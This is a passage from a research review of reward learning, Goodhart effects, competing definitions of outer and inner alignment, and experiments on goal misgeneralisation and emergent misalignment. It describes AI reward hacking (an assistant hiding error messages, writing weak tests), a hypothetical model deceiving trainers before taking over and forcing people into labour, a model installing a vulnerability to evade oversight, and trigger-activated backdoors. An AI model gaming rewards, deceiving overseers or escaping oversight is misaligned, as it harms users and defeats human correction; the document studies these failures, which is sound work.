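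Suppose a person compares short clips of behaviour and prefers one that ends in the queue to one that ends on an ordinary day, because the queue leads to the concert. Standard reward learning assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, so it credits the queue itself with the value of what comes later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. The learned reward is then about 195 higher for the queue than for an ordinary day, and about 198 higher for the concert. A policy that maximises this learned reward stays in the queue forever, because it can collect 195 every day by waiting but 198 only once per cycle.

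A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives queueing a value of 2, a full cycle earns 202 in 102 days, or 1.98 per day, while staying in the queue earns 2 per day.

This result covers only one kind of environment, so it isn't a no free lunch theorem either. The damage is severe when the real goal is hard to reach frequently and an unpleasant step on the way to it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other environments with these features, but they leave the general theorem to future work. A learner could avoid the mistake by using a model of choice that separates present rewards from expected future ones, although the smaller mistake above suggests the separation would have to be quite accurate.

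### Low error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on a sample of outputs. A low average error on that sample holds for the policy that produced it, but training against the reward model changes the policy and therefore the outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a distribution shift. Developers cause this shift themselves, unlike a change in what customers ask for.

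*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case that shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a coding assistant fixes bugs acceptably in 999 answers out of 1,000, and in the other it hides the error message and leaves the bug in place. Acceptable answers have a true reward of 0 and the bad one has −1. The reward model scores the acceptable answers correctly but gives the bad one +1. Its error is 2 on one answer in 1,000, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

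The developers now have the assistant write N answers to each request and return the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-N, returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the N answers is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Answers per request | Share of returned answers that are bad | Mean squared error on returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
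| 100 | 9.5% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 3.97 |

Every row uses the same reward model, and only the selection of answers changes. As the search becomes more thorough, a larger share of the selected answers are ones the reward model scores wrongly.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The share of bad answers becomes

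0.001 × e^β / (0.001 × e^β + 0.999).

If bad answers start at one in 1,000, they make up 13 percent of the outputs at β = 5, half at β = 6.9 and 96 percent at β = 10. Making them 1,000 times rarer, at one in a million, only doubles the β at which they make up half of the outputs, to 13.8.

Labelling more of the starting model's outputs may not fix the problem. Suppose one in 1,000 of its answers is bad, the bad answers are split equally among 100 kinds, and each human label corrects the reward model for only one kind. By a theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues, even after 71,000 labels on these outputs, training with β = 10 has at least a 95 percent chance of producing a model that gives bad answers more than 70 percent of the time. If the developers instead label outputs from a distribution that gives extra weight to whatever an optimised model might produce, about 1,500 labels are enough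 to correct every kind with the same confidence. This method assumes that the reward model is not too far from the true reward, which developers usually can't verify. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, the method reduced exploitation of the reward model's mistakes, while labelling the starting model's outputs did not.

The two distributions differ in coverage, meaning how often the labelled data include the outputs that matter later. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that regret is at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under an optimised policy and its probability in the labelled data, over a range of policies between the trained one and the ideal one. In the coding example with β = 10, training makes bad answers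 957 times as common, so the bound is about 5 × 957 × 0.004 = 19. The actual regret, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is about 1.6, and the bound gives no useful guarantee here despite the low error.

No clever use of the same reward model can remove the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any method of choosing responses, there is a case in which its regret is at least

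¼ × √(C × mean squared error).

Here C measures how much more often a good comparison policy gives its responses than the starting model does. If the good policy always gives a response that the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and a mean squared error of 0.0001 allows a regret of 0.25 when rewards range from 0 to 1. If the starting model produces that response once in 100 attempts, C is 100, and the same error allows a regret of 0.025.

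These theorems show what can happen, and experiments give some idea of how often it does. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, with pairs of true and imperfect rewards at various distances from each other. In 19.3 percent of them, stronger optimisation of the imperfect reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while in the others the true reward often kept rising.

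The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) discusses the case where the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise. Choosing the highest score then partly selects for high noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread, on average only half of the top-scoring response's lead over a typical response comes from higher true reward. But the true reward still rises with stricter selection, unlike in the coding example, where the errors are concentrated on bad answers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control, where higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy that maximised speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers.

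One way to avoid these results is to collect data that cover the outputs an optimised policy will produce. Another is pessimism, which discounts high scores where the reward model has little supporting data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares pessimism with simple maximisation of the learned reward. Maximisation requires data that cover every policy the learner might choose, while pessimism requires coverage only of the good policy one hopes to match. However, pessimism also requires a rough estimate of how wrong the reward model could be. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-N that achieves the best possible regret in their setting and doesn't get worse as the number of responses grows.

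Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark. Good results on ordinary bug fixes could no longer make up for hidden error messages. Developers would hold some requirements out of training to test whether success extends to them. With the simplest method, estimating the difference in success between training and held-out requirements to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,500 held-out requirements, with ten test cases each, and as many draws from the training requirements. The guarantee assumes that the held-out requirements come from the same distribution as those that will matter later, so it doesn't cover a kind of requirement that nobody thought to include.

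### Learning the reward before seeing the candidates

The usual procedure is to learn a reward model first and then use it to choose among responses. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, show that this order can itself cause failure. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the starting model produces a good one with at least some fixed probability. The learner sees labelled responses to a sample of prompts. It then has to pick a good response to a new prompt from a set of candidates large enough to almost certainly contain one.

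The central example is easiest to picture with medicine. There are five doses, numbered 1 to 5, and each patient has a highest safe dose between 1 and 4, unrelated to any other patient's. Doses up to and including that one are good, and higher doses are bad. For each patient, the starting model suggests either the highest safe dose or the next one up, with equal probability.

A learner that decides in advance which doses are good for a new patient has nothing to base the decision on. If it labels doses 1 and 2 good and the rest bad, it chooses correctly between 2 and 3, but it has to guess between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5, because both candidates have the same label. Over the four equally likely pairs, it picks an unsafe dose 37.5 percent of the time. No other fixed labelling does better, and with many more doses the failure rate approaches 50 percent. A learner that waits for the candidates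 can choose the lowest dose, which is always safe.

Hanneke and colleagues also determine exactly when success is possible. The alignment dimension of a set of reward functions is the length of the longest list of response pairs with this property: however you choose one response from each pair, some reward function in the set makes the chosen responses good and the others bad. The set is learnable if and only if this dimension is finite. In the medical example it is 0, because a higher dose is never good when a lower one is bad. It is infinite if every reward function is possible and there are infinitely many prompts. The learner then faces the same difficulty as in the original no free lunch theorem, since the labels it has seen give no information about which response is better on a new prompt. Unlike the original theorem, though, this result is about the worst case and doesn't show that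 all learners perform equally well on average.

When the dimension is finite, the learner can be trained to compare two responses and then hold a tournament among the candidates. Suppose there are two good candidates and three bad ones, and every comparison between a good and a bad one is correct. Each good candidate then wins at least three times, while a bad one can beat only the other two bad ones, so a candidate with the most wins must be good.

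The result that learning the reward first can fail applies to rewards that take only two values, such as pass or fail. Ordinary reward models give continuous scores. In the medical example, if the score fell as the dose rose, choosing the highest-scoring option would always give the safe one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether continuous scores can always make the usual procedure work.

### The cost of agreeing on rewards

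All of these theorems assume a single true reward. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes for several people and AI systems to agree on many objectives. There are N participants and M objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective's average value differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs a number of bits at least proportional to

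M × N² × log(1/ε),

even if the participants reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Ten times as many objectives require ten times as much communication by this measure, and ten times as many participants require a hundred times as much.

Nayebi describes this as a "No-Free-Lunch" principle because adding objectives always requires more communication. It shares its name with the original no free lunch theorem, but Nayebi's theorem is a lower bound on communication and doesn't compare learners over all possible problems. The communication required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes prohibitive only if that number is enormous. The participants may also agree on the wrong thing.

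Nayebi also shows that if two participants' initial beliefs differ only by a small amount ν, a method that relies on random sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin, or about a million samples for a difference of one in a million. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, but the theorem shows only that sampling can miss rare situations. Reward hacking follows only if the reward is also wrong in those situations and training leads the policy towards them, as it does in the coding example. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating the checks on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

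## What it means for a reward function to be correct

Nobody has a copy of the true reward, so developers can't directly measure a reward function's error against it. Researchers have proposed other tests of whether a reward function is correct, and they usually call a correct one "outer aligned". "Inner alignment" is roughly the question of whether the trained system pursues what the reward function rewards. Definitions differ, and researchers mainly disagree about whether they can judge a reward function without considering the inputs it is used on.

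### Every optimal model must be aligned

Evan Hubinger and colleagues initially described outer alignment as aligning the loss function with the intended goal. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so training tries to make it small.) Hubinger later found this too vague. If the loss had to match the goal exactly, apart from a change of scale, hardly any loss would count as aligned.

Hubinger's replacement is outer alignment at optimum. A loss function L has this property if every possible model that minimizes L is aligned, meaning that it is at least trying to do what people want. An aligned model can still make mistakes. For example, a model that perfectly imitated careful people would repeat their errors, but Hubinger would still call it aligned.

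For example, suppose the file assistant's reward function gives 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one on all 1,048,576 kinds of file. Any model that is optimal on all of them takes the right action every time, so the reward function is correct. A reward function that gives 1 for deleting signed contracts is incorrect, because every optimal model deletes them.

Hubinger had two reasons for judging the loss by itself. One is that an objective can outlast the rest of a training setup. Researchers soon replaced the plain networks they first used to classify images, but they have kept getting better at training image classifiers. The other is that stronger optimisation can break the link between a flawed reward and good behaviour, as it did when the coding assistant's developers selected the best of 5,000 answers. If all optimal models are aligned, the link holds once optimisation is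 complete, though it can still fail before then.

Hubinger used the definition to compare training methods. One method trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. Researchers can describe its optimum, which is a large tree of people consulting other people. Another method trains the model to give answers that such a person approves of. Nobody knows what the most approved answers would look like, and people can be fooled.

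One objection is that a model can do harm while computing a harmless answer. For any optimal model, there is another that gives the same answers but breaks into its computer's operating system while working them out. A loss that depends only on the answers gives both models the same value, so both are optimal and no such loss is outer aligned. Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every channel through which it affects the world. This answers the objection but makes the definition much harder to satisfy. A loss that scores only text doesn't depend on the other channels, so some of its optimal models are still harmful.

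### Memorisation and infinite data

The definition also leaves open which inputs a model has to be optimal on. If only the million scored kinds of file count, a lookup table with the right answer for each is optimal, whatever it does with the other 48,576 kinds.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger therefore added an assumption, "the limit of perfect training and infinite data", which a footnote explains as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. An objective function is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it in that limit are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for the goal it appears to pursue takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

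Richard Ngo objected that a model only ever encounters finitely many inputs, so memorising the answers to them would be enough. Ngo assumed that Hubinger meant every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that the model only has to give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives, including in deployment, because a condition covering all possible inputs would be harder to define and stronger than necessary. Another participant thought this missed Ngo's point. A memoriser always gets a perfect score on a finite set, but it doesn't seem to be trying to do what people want. If it isn't, then no objective can be outer aligned, because the memoriser will always be one of the optimal models.

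Once the definition covers deployment inputs, memorisation is much less of a practical worry. The lookup table would need the right answer for every file that customers will ever bring, so it would handle all of them correctly, but developers can't build that table from their training data. The infinite-data assumption removes the difference between training inputs and new inputs, so inductive bias no longer matters. Hubinger intended this, so that the definition would concern only the objective. As a result, deception always counts as an inner problem. A model that behaves well in training and later acts against its users must do badly on some deployment input, so it isn't optimal.

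Everything the assumption leaves out has to go somewhere else, and Hubinger divides it into several properties:

- *Objective robustness*: the best policy for the goal a model appears to pursue is also acceptable by the standard of the objective it was trained on.
- *Inner alignment*: the same condition for a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The test then uses the goal of that search.
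- *Capability robustness*: the model performs well on its apparent goal even on inputs unlike its training data.

Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. With capability robustness as well, the model avoids harmful actions in fact.

A reviewer of Hubinger's post questioned two of these ideas. Hubinger defines the apparent goal as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, but the reviewer found it far from clear what "perfect" means. This is a serious problem because Mindermann and Armstrong proved that any behaviour is compatible with every reward function. The reviewer also questioned capability robustness, and took the no free lunch theorems to imply that no agent can perform too well on unfamiliar inputs unless something limits what those inputs can be.

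John Wentworth raised a different problem in the discussion of *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. If "infinite data" combines training and deployment data, someone has to decide how much of each to include, for example 25 percent training data or 98 percent. Hubinger answered that the mix doesn't matter in supervised learning, where a perfect model is right about every data point, however rare. Wentworth replied that this works only if identical inputs always have the same label, and gave the example of a system that detects cancer in MRI scans. A scan doesn't always show whether the patient has cancer, so with unlimited data the same image would come from some patients with cancer and some without.

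Suppose that 60 percent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data but only 30 percent do in deployment, and that the image is equally common in both. If 25 percent of the combined data come from training, 37.5 percent of these patients have cancer, so the best single answer is "no cancer". If 98 percent come from training, 59.4 percent have cancer, so the best single answer is "cancer". Real scans rarely repeat exactly, but Wentworth pointed out that the same thing happens with any images that a learner treats alike.

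Evaluating models only on the deployment distribution avoids this problem, and Wentworth accepted such a definition as valid. But the objective is then correct only for a particular mix of inputs. Hubinger also conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down in such cases.

### Where the right answers come from

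Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that "optimal performance" has no meaning without both a loss function and a distribution of data. The distribution can be easier or harder to supply depending on where the correct answers come from, and Finnveden distinguishes four cases.

With *mechanistic labelling*, a program can check success, as in chess, so optimal performance is unambiguous. This applies to the coding assistant whenever a task comes with its own tests.

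With *real-world labelling*, the labels come from what later happens, as when a system predicts everything a camera will record. Optimal performance is again fairly clear, but the predictions can change what happens if people act on them. The system might get its lowest loss from predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable, such as one in which everyone is dead. Such an objective may be outer misaligned even though every label is accurate.

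With *human labelling*, people label only the training data. Finnveden defines the correct answer on a new input as what the labeller would have said if given that input, with the rest of the world unchanged. For example, a programmer who rated only code during training would presumably have given some rating to a letter of condolence.

The last case is *unlabelled* data, such as the text from which a language model first learns. Here there is no labeller to separate from the rest of the world. If a text begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", the model has to work out what sort of person is writing and what sort of world that person lives in. Defining the best continuation of every possible prompt requires a distribution over far more text than exists. Finnveden considers three ways to get one:

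- Start from a universal prior, such as Solomonoff's weighting of programs, and update it on the training text. This prior may give weight to worlds whose inhabitants predict correctly for a while in order to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Almost nothing would then count as outer aligned, so Finnveden rejects the option.
- Ask how people would continue the text if they became extremely good at predicting it. Making sense of this beyond human ability would mean solving many alignment problems first.
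- Consider all the ways history could have gone since, say, the creation of the internet, if random events at the quantum level had turned out differently. Keep the histories in which the same model, trained on the same text, exists in 2020, and use the text that its developers held back from training. Finnveden thinks this mostly works but is wary of how contrived it is.

Finnveden disputes Hubinger's classification of some proposals for prediction systems as outer misaligned. Hubinger classified them this way because the universal prior contains scheming agents. Finnveden replies that a model which answers every science question correctly cannot scheme, since changing any answer would make that answer wrong. The danger is that developers can't distinguish this model from one that has only been right so far. Finnveden treats this as an inner alignment problem because it concerns generalisation.

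### The objective together with its training environment

Wentworth takes the opposite approach and counts the training environment as part of the objective, so outer alignment fails if any system could do well in training and badly in deployment. Suppose training produces a policy that contains a malicious planner. If the policy earns the highest possible training reward, it is optimal for the objective and environment together, so outer alignment failed. If it doesn't, the training algorithm failed to find the best policy. On this view, inner alignment is a separate problem only in the second case.

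Evolution provides an example of each. Wanting birth control didn't reduce people's number of offspring before birth control existed, so Wentworth calls it an outer failure, caused by a mismatch between the ancestral environment and the modern one. Some gene variants exploit a weakness in the search itself by biasing which genes an organism passes on, so they can persist even though they somewhat reduce its number of offspring.

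Ngo objects that nearly every problem then becomes an outer one. The objection extends even to faults that appeared in training and survived, since one could blame them on the proportions of the training data. A later commenter gave an extreme case where someone adds a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. Some policy behaves well when it sees a 0 and badly when it sees a 1, so these marks alone are enough for an outer failure.

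Wentworth answered that the training procedure has to be robust only to the shifts that matter, and that methods which learn causal structure aim at this. But the original definition covers *all* systems that do well in training. By the proof of underdetermination, almost every realistic setup fails that definition, and it can't be used to rank one setup above another. A commenter on *A misalignment taxonomy* similarly argued that, since any failure to generalise can be described as a failure to specify, it is more useful to ask whether the objective matches the intention and whether the AI matches the objective.

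Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also include the data in the objective, since each of their requirements has its own input distribution, loss function and threshold. But they judge the system that training produced rather than every system that could have done well.

Their "mis-alignment gap" is a system's average violation over all the requirements that matter minus its average over those used in training. The violation of a requirement is the square of the amount by which the system's loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For example, a loss of 0.3 against a threshold of 0.1 gives a violation of 0.04. A small gap can also mean that the system does equally badly on both sets of requirements. The measure's usefulness also depends on whether the full set captures what people want.

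### Judging feedback only on training inputs

Rohin Shah, a lead author of the paper on goal misgeneralisation, prefers to leave new inputs out of the definition of a correct reward. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Shah proposed that outer alignment means the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment means the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. Only inner alignment matters in the end, and outer alignment is one way of achieving it. By this definition, nothing is wrong with a reward of +100 for stepping on lava if the training maps contain no lava.

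The advantage is that people can check it. They can examine the feedback on situations that actually occurred, without imagining every situation that might come up. Shah and colleagues draw the same line when they say that goal misgeneralisation can occur even though all the feedback in training was correct. In their definition, it occurs in a new setting if three conditions hold:

- the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal there;
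- its behaviour isn't consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model counts as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

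A causal argument also supports Shah's view. A reward that developers would have given on an unscored input has no effect on the trained model. Suppose the file assistant's reward program has a wrong entry for tax records, and no tax record came up in training. If the developers correct the entry and repeat the training with the same inputs and random numbers, they get an identical model.

This argument applies to a policy that developers train once and then leave unchanged. The wrong entry can change what a system does if the system also uses its reward function to choose among several responses in deployment, or if developers reuse the program for a later round of training that includes tax records. Correct feedback on the old inputs gives developers no assurance that the program is correct on the new ones.

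### Looking for the cause of a failure

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo gives several ways to distinguish the two and recommends switching between them. The first applies when a policy behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function gives that behaviour a high reward, and inner if it gives a low one. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure and counts as neither.

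Extending the original reward to a new environment works when that environment resembles the old one, such as when playing Go against a person instead of a program. When the two environments are very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, and the same behaviour can be an outer failure under one and an inner failure under another. Ngo worries most about policies that stay competent across such large changes, and the definition is least clear in these cases.

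Ngo's second framing classifies misbehaviour by its main cause, which is incorrect training rewards in an outer failure and inductive biases in an inner one. Rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the policy would have misbehaved under almost any rewards the developers could have given. This test doesn't require knowing what the old reward function would give in a new environment. Shah considers it an improvement but notes that there is often no single root cause.

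The third framing looks inside the policy. Ngo defines goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that are strongly correlated with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A final goal keeps this correlation when one controls for other features. For example, if a policy values money only for what it buys, money is not a final goal. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and the failure is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. (A further framing covers systems that keep learning in deployment.)

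These tests depend on what developers can reward. If developers learn to reward a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour, they can prevent more failures by changing rewards, so more failures count as outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage because it turns obscure problems into ones that developers can see and correct.

### The pull-request scenarios

Shah tested researchers' use of the two terms with two short scenarios. In the first, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each one and merge it into the program if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, they always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

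In the second scenario, the training is the same, but the system had noticed it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about these scenarios. Most called the first outer misalignment, and nearly all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more information, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first can't be clearly outer misalignment. Shah guessed that people say "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it describes the system's reasoning, although most failures involve both.

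The answers below come directly from the definitions. The table also includes Hubinger's more recent usage, from *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). There, outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways.

| Definition | Scenario 1: farms after deployment | Scenario 2: farms planned during training |
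|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2020: all models optimal on every input they meet are aligned | Outer if the reward is for merged requests, inner if it is for useful ones | The same, though Hubinger classes deception as inner |
| Finnveden: the right answer is what the labeller would have said | Inner, since a programmer in ordinary conditions would reject the requests | Inner |
| Wentworth: objective and training environment together | Outer if the policy earned the highest training reward, otherwise a failure of the search | The same |
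| Shah, if good feedback means rewarding good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Shah, if good feedback means rewarding good outputs chosen for good reasons | Unclear | Outer |
| Ngo, by the original reward in the new setting | Outer if merging earns the reward there, inner if usefulness does | The same |
| Ngo, by cause | Inner if only a large change in training rewards would have prevented it | The same |
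| Ngo, by goals | Unclear until someone identifies the system's goals | The goal is misaligned, and the test by cause then applies |
| Hubinger, 2025 | Inner | Inner |

The answers under Hubinger's 2020 definition and Ngo's first framing depend on whether the programmers' reward was for useful requests or for merged ones. The training data can't settle this, because the useful requests in training were the same ones that were merged. Finnveden's rule for human labels does settle it, but only because it specifies asking a programmer in ordinary conditions instead of one on a farm.

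Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related scenario in which the training feedback is flawed. The system's reward depends on how many of its pull requests go into use. It learns to write mediocre tests that its code passes easily, and the reviewers miss some subtle faults. After it gains more permissions, it introduces a vulnerability that lets it install code without oversight. The paper lists two reasons for the failure, incorrect inputs to training and flawed reasoning in the model, and warns that these categories may not be clearly separable. Shah raised the same difficulty about mixed cases, since there is no obvious number of bad rewards at which an inner failure becomes an outer one.

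### Which disagreements affect what developers should fix

Much of the argument between Wentworth, Ngo and Hubinger is about words. Wentworth later restated the original claim in the others' terms, saying that a correct objective, no generalisation error and full optimisation together produce an aligned system. All three can accept that, and all would want developers to deal with the difference between training and deployment, but they disagree about whether to call this work "outer" alignment.

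*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes a similar case. An AI system that earns reward for correct answers kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. One person blames the reward function for not penalising kidnapping, and another blames the training process for generalising badly from a reward that was fine for answering questions. The post proposes stating in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This settles whether the failure counts as outer or inner misalignment, but developers still have to decide how to prevent the kidnapping.

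Other disagreements affect what developers work on. Someone who judges a reward function by its values on all inputs has a reason to correct the value it assigns to tax records. On Shah's view, that correction changes nothing unless a tax record appears in training. Shah is right about a policy that developers train once, and they should work on scoring more kinds of input or changing how the model generalises.

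Whether good feedback must take account of the system's reasons matters even more. In the second scenario, the programmers could judge every pull request correctly and their feedback would still never push the system to change, because it would keep writing useful ones as long as it believed it was in training. If feedback should also depend on why the system wrote them, developers need a way to find out, such as tools for examining its internal activity.

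People also disagree about how strong the guarantee should be. Hubinger's definition covers every optimal model. A commenter on the post about kidnapping asks only that outcomes would be good enough if the actual AI system maximised the reward as well as it could. Human ratings might meet this standard for a system that can't deceive the raters but fail it for a more capable successor, so developers would have to check again with each new system. Alex Turner rejects the premise that a reward has to express the goal, and in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* treats reward as a chisel that shapes the model.

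Shah advises against using the terms "outer" and "inner" even when planning how to build an aligned system, because they mislead people in practice. Shah would rather discuss the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and the information the model has that its overseers lack.

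## What trained systems have done on new inputs

In principle, policies with the same training scores can behave differently on other inputs, but each training run produces only one policy. To find out which policies training tends to produce, researchers have trained many copies of a system on the same data, or tested trained systems on changed inputs.

### A hundred copies of one language model

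*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same examples to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small final component. On unseen examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

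A second test used sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent. All the copies did almost equally well on the first test, so it couldn't have revealed this difference.

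McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach any of many solutions with similarly low error, and that small random differences decide which. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that fits this account, in which the copies that handled such sentences and the copies that relied on word matching lay in separate low-error regions of the space of weights.

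The copies also shared a bias towards word matching, and chance affected how far each one followed it. Their average accuracy on the swapped sentences was just 19 percent, and no copy scored above 4 percent when the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor". The bias arose because word matching worked well enough on the training examples that the labels did little to make the copies learn the grammar, not because the labels were wrong.

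In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained each system, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed for its random numbers. They then ran stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to check behaviour that matters in practice. Results on the stress tests varied from run to run, even though results on ordinary held-out data stayed the same.

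D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the training labels. The wrong rule therefore scores better in training than the right one, and every retrained copy should learn it. In an underspecified system the two rules score equally well, so a good model may exist that training is not likely to find.

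### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

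The reward was correct on both the training and test levels, because the program gives 10 for the coin wherever it is. The failure was therefore entirely in how the policy generalised.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that gain may have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

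When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and further randomisation helped more. Shah and colleagues spread coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. Running to the end no longer earned full reward on every training level, so training scores could differ between an agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the end.

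A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

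Some of the experiments show which features these agents favour. One agent earned its reward in training by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases that counted. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape. The training rewards fit either aim, so they don't determine the reward in the test any more than they determine the policy.

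Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or that they achieve more often. Collecting keys is an example of the second kind. But the researchers built each game so that a substitute would work in training, so these results don't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

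### From insecure code to wider misconduct

The game-playing agents started with no knowledge of coins or cheese. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people and machines behave, and this can affect how it generalises from a narrow task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The team first reported and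 named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The models gave more misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data in format, for example by asking for the answer as Python code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model extensively and find nothing wrong.

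In control experiments, training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The same outputs therefore generalised differently depending on the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the generalisation depends on the intent the training examples seem to convey.

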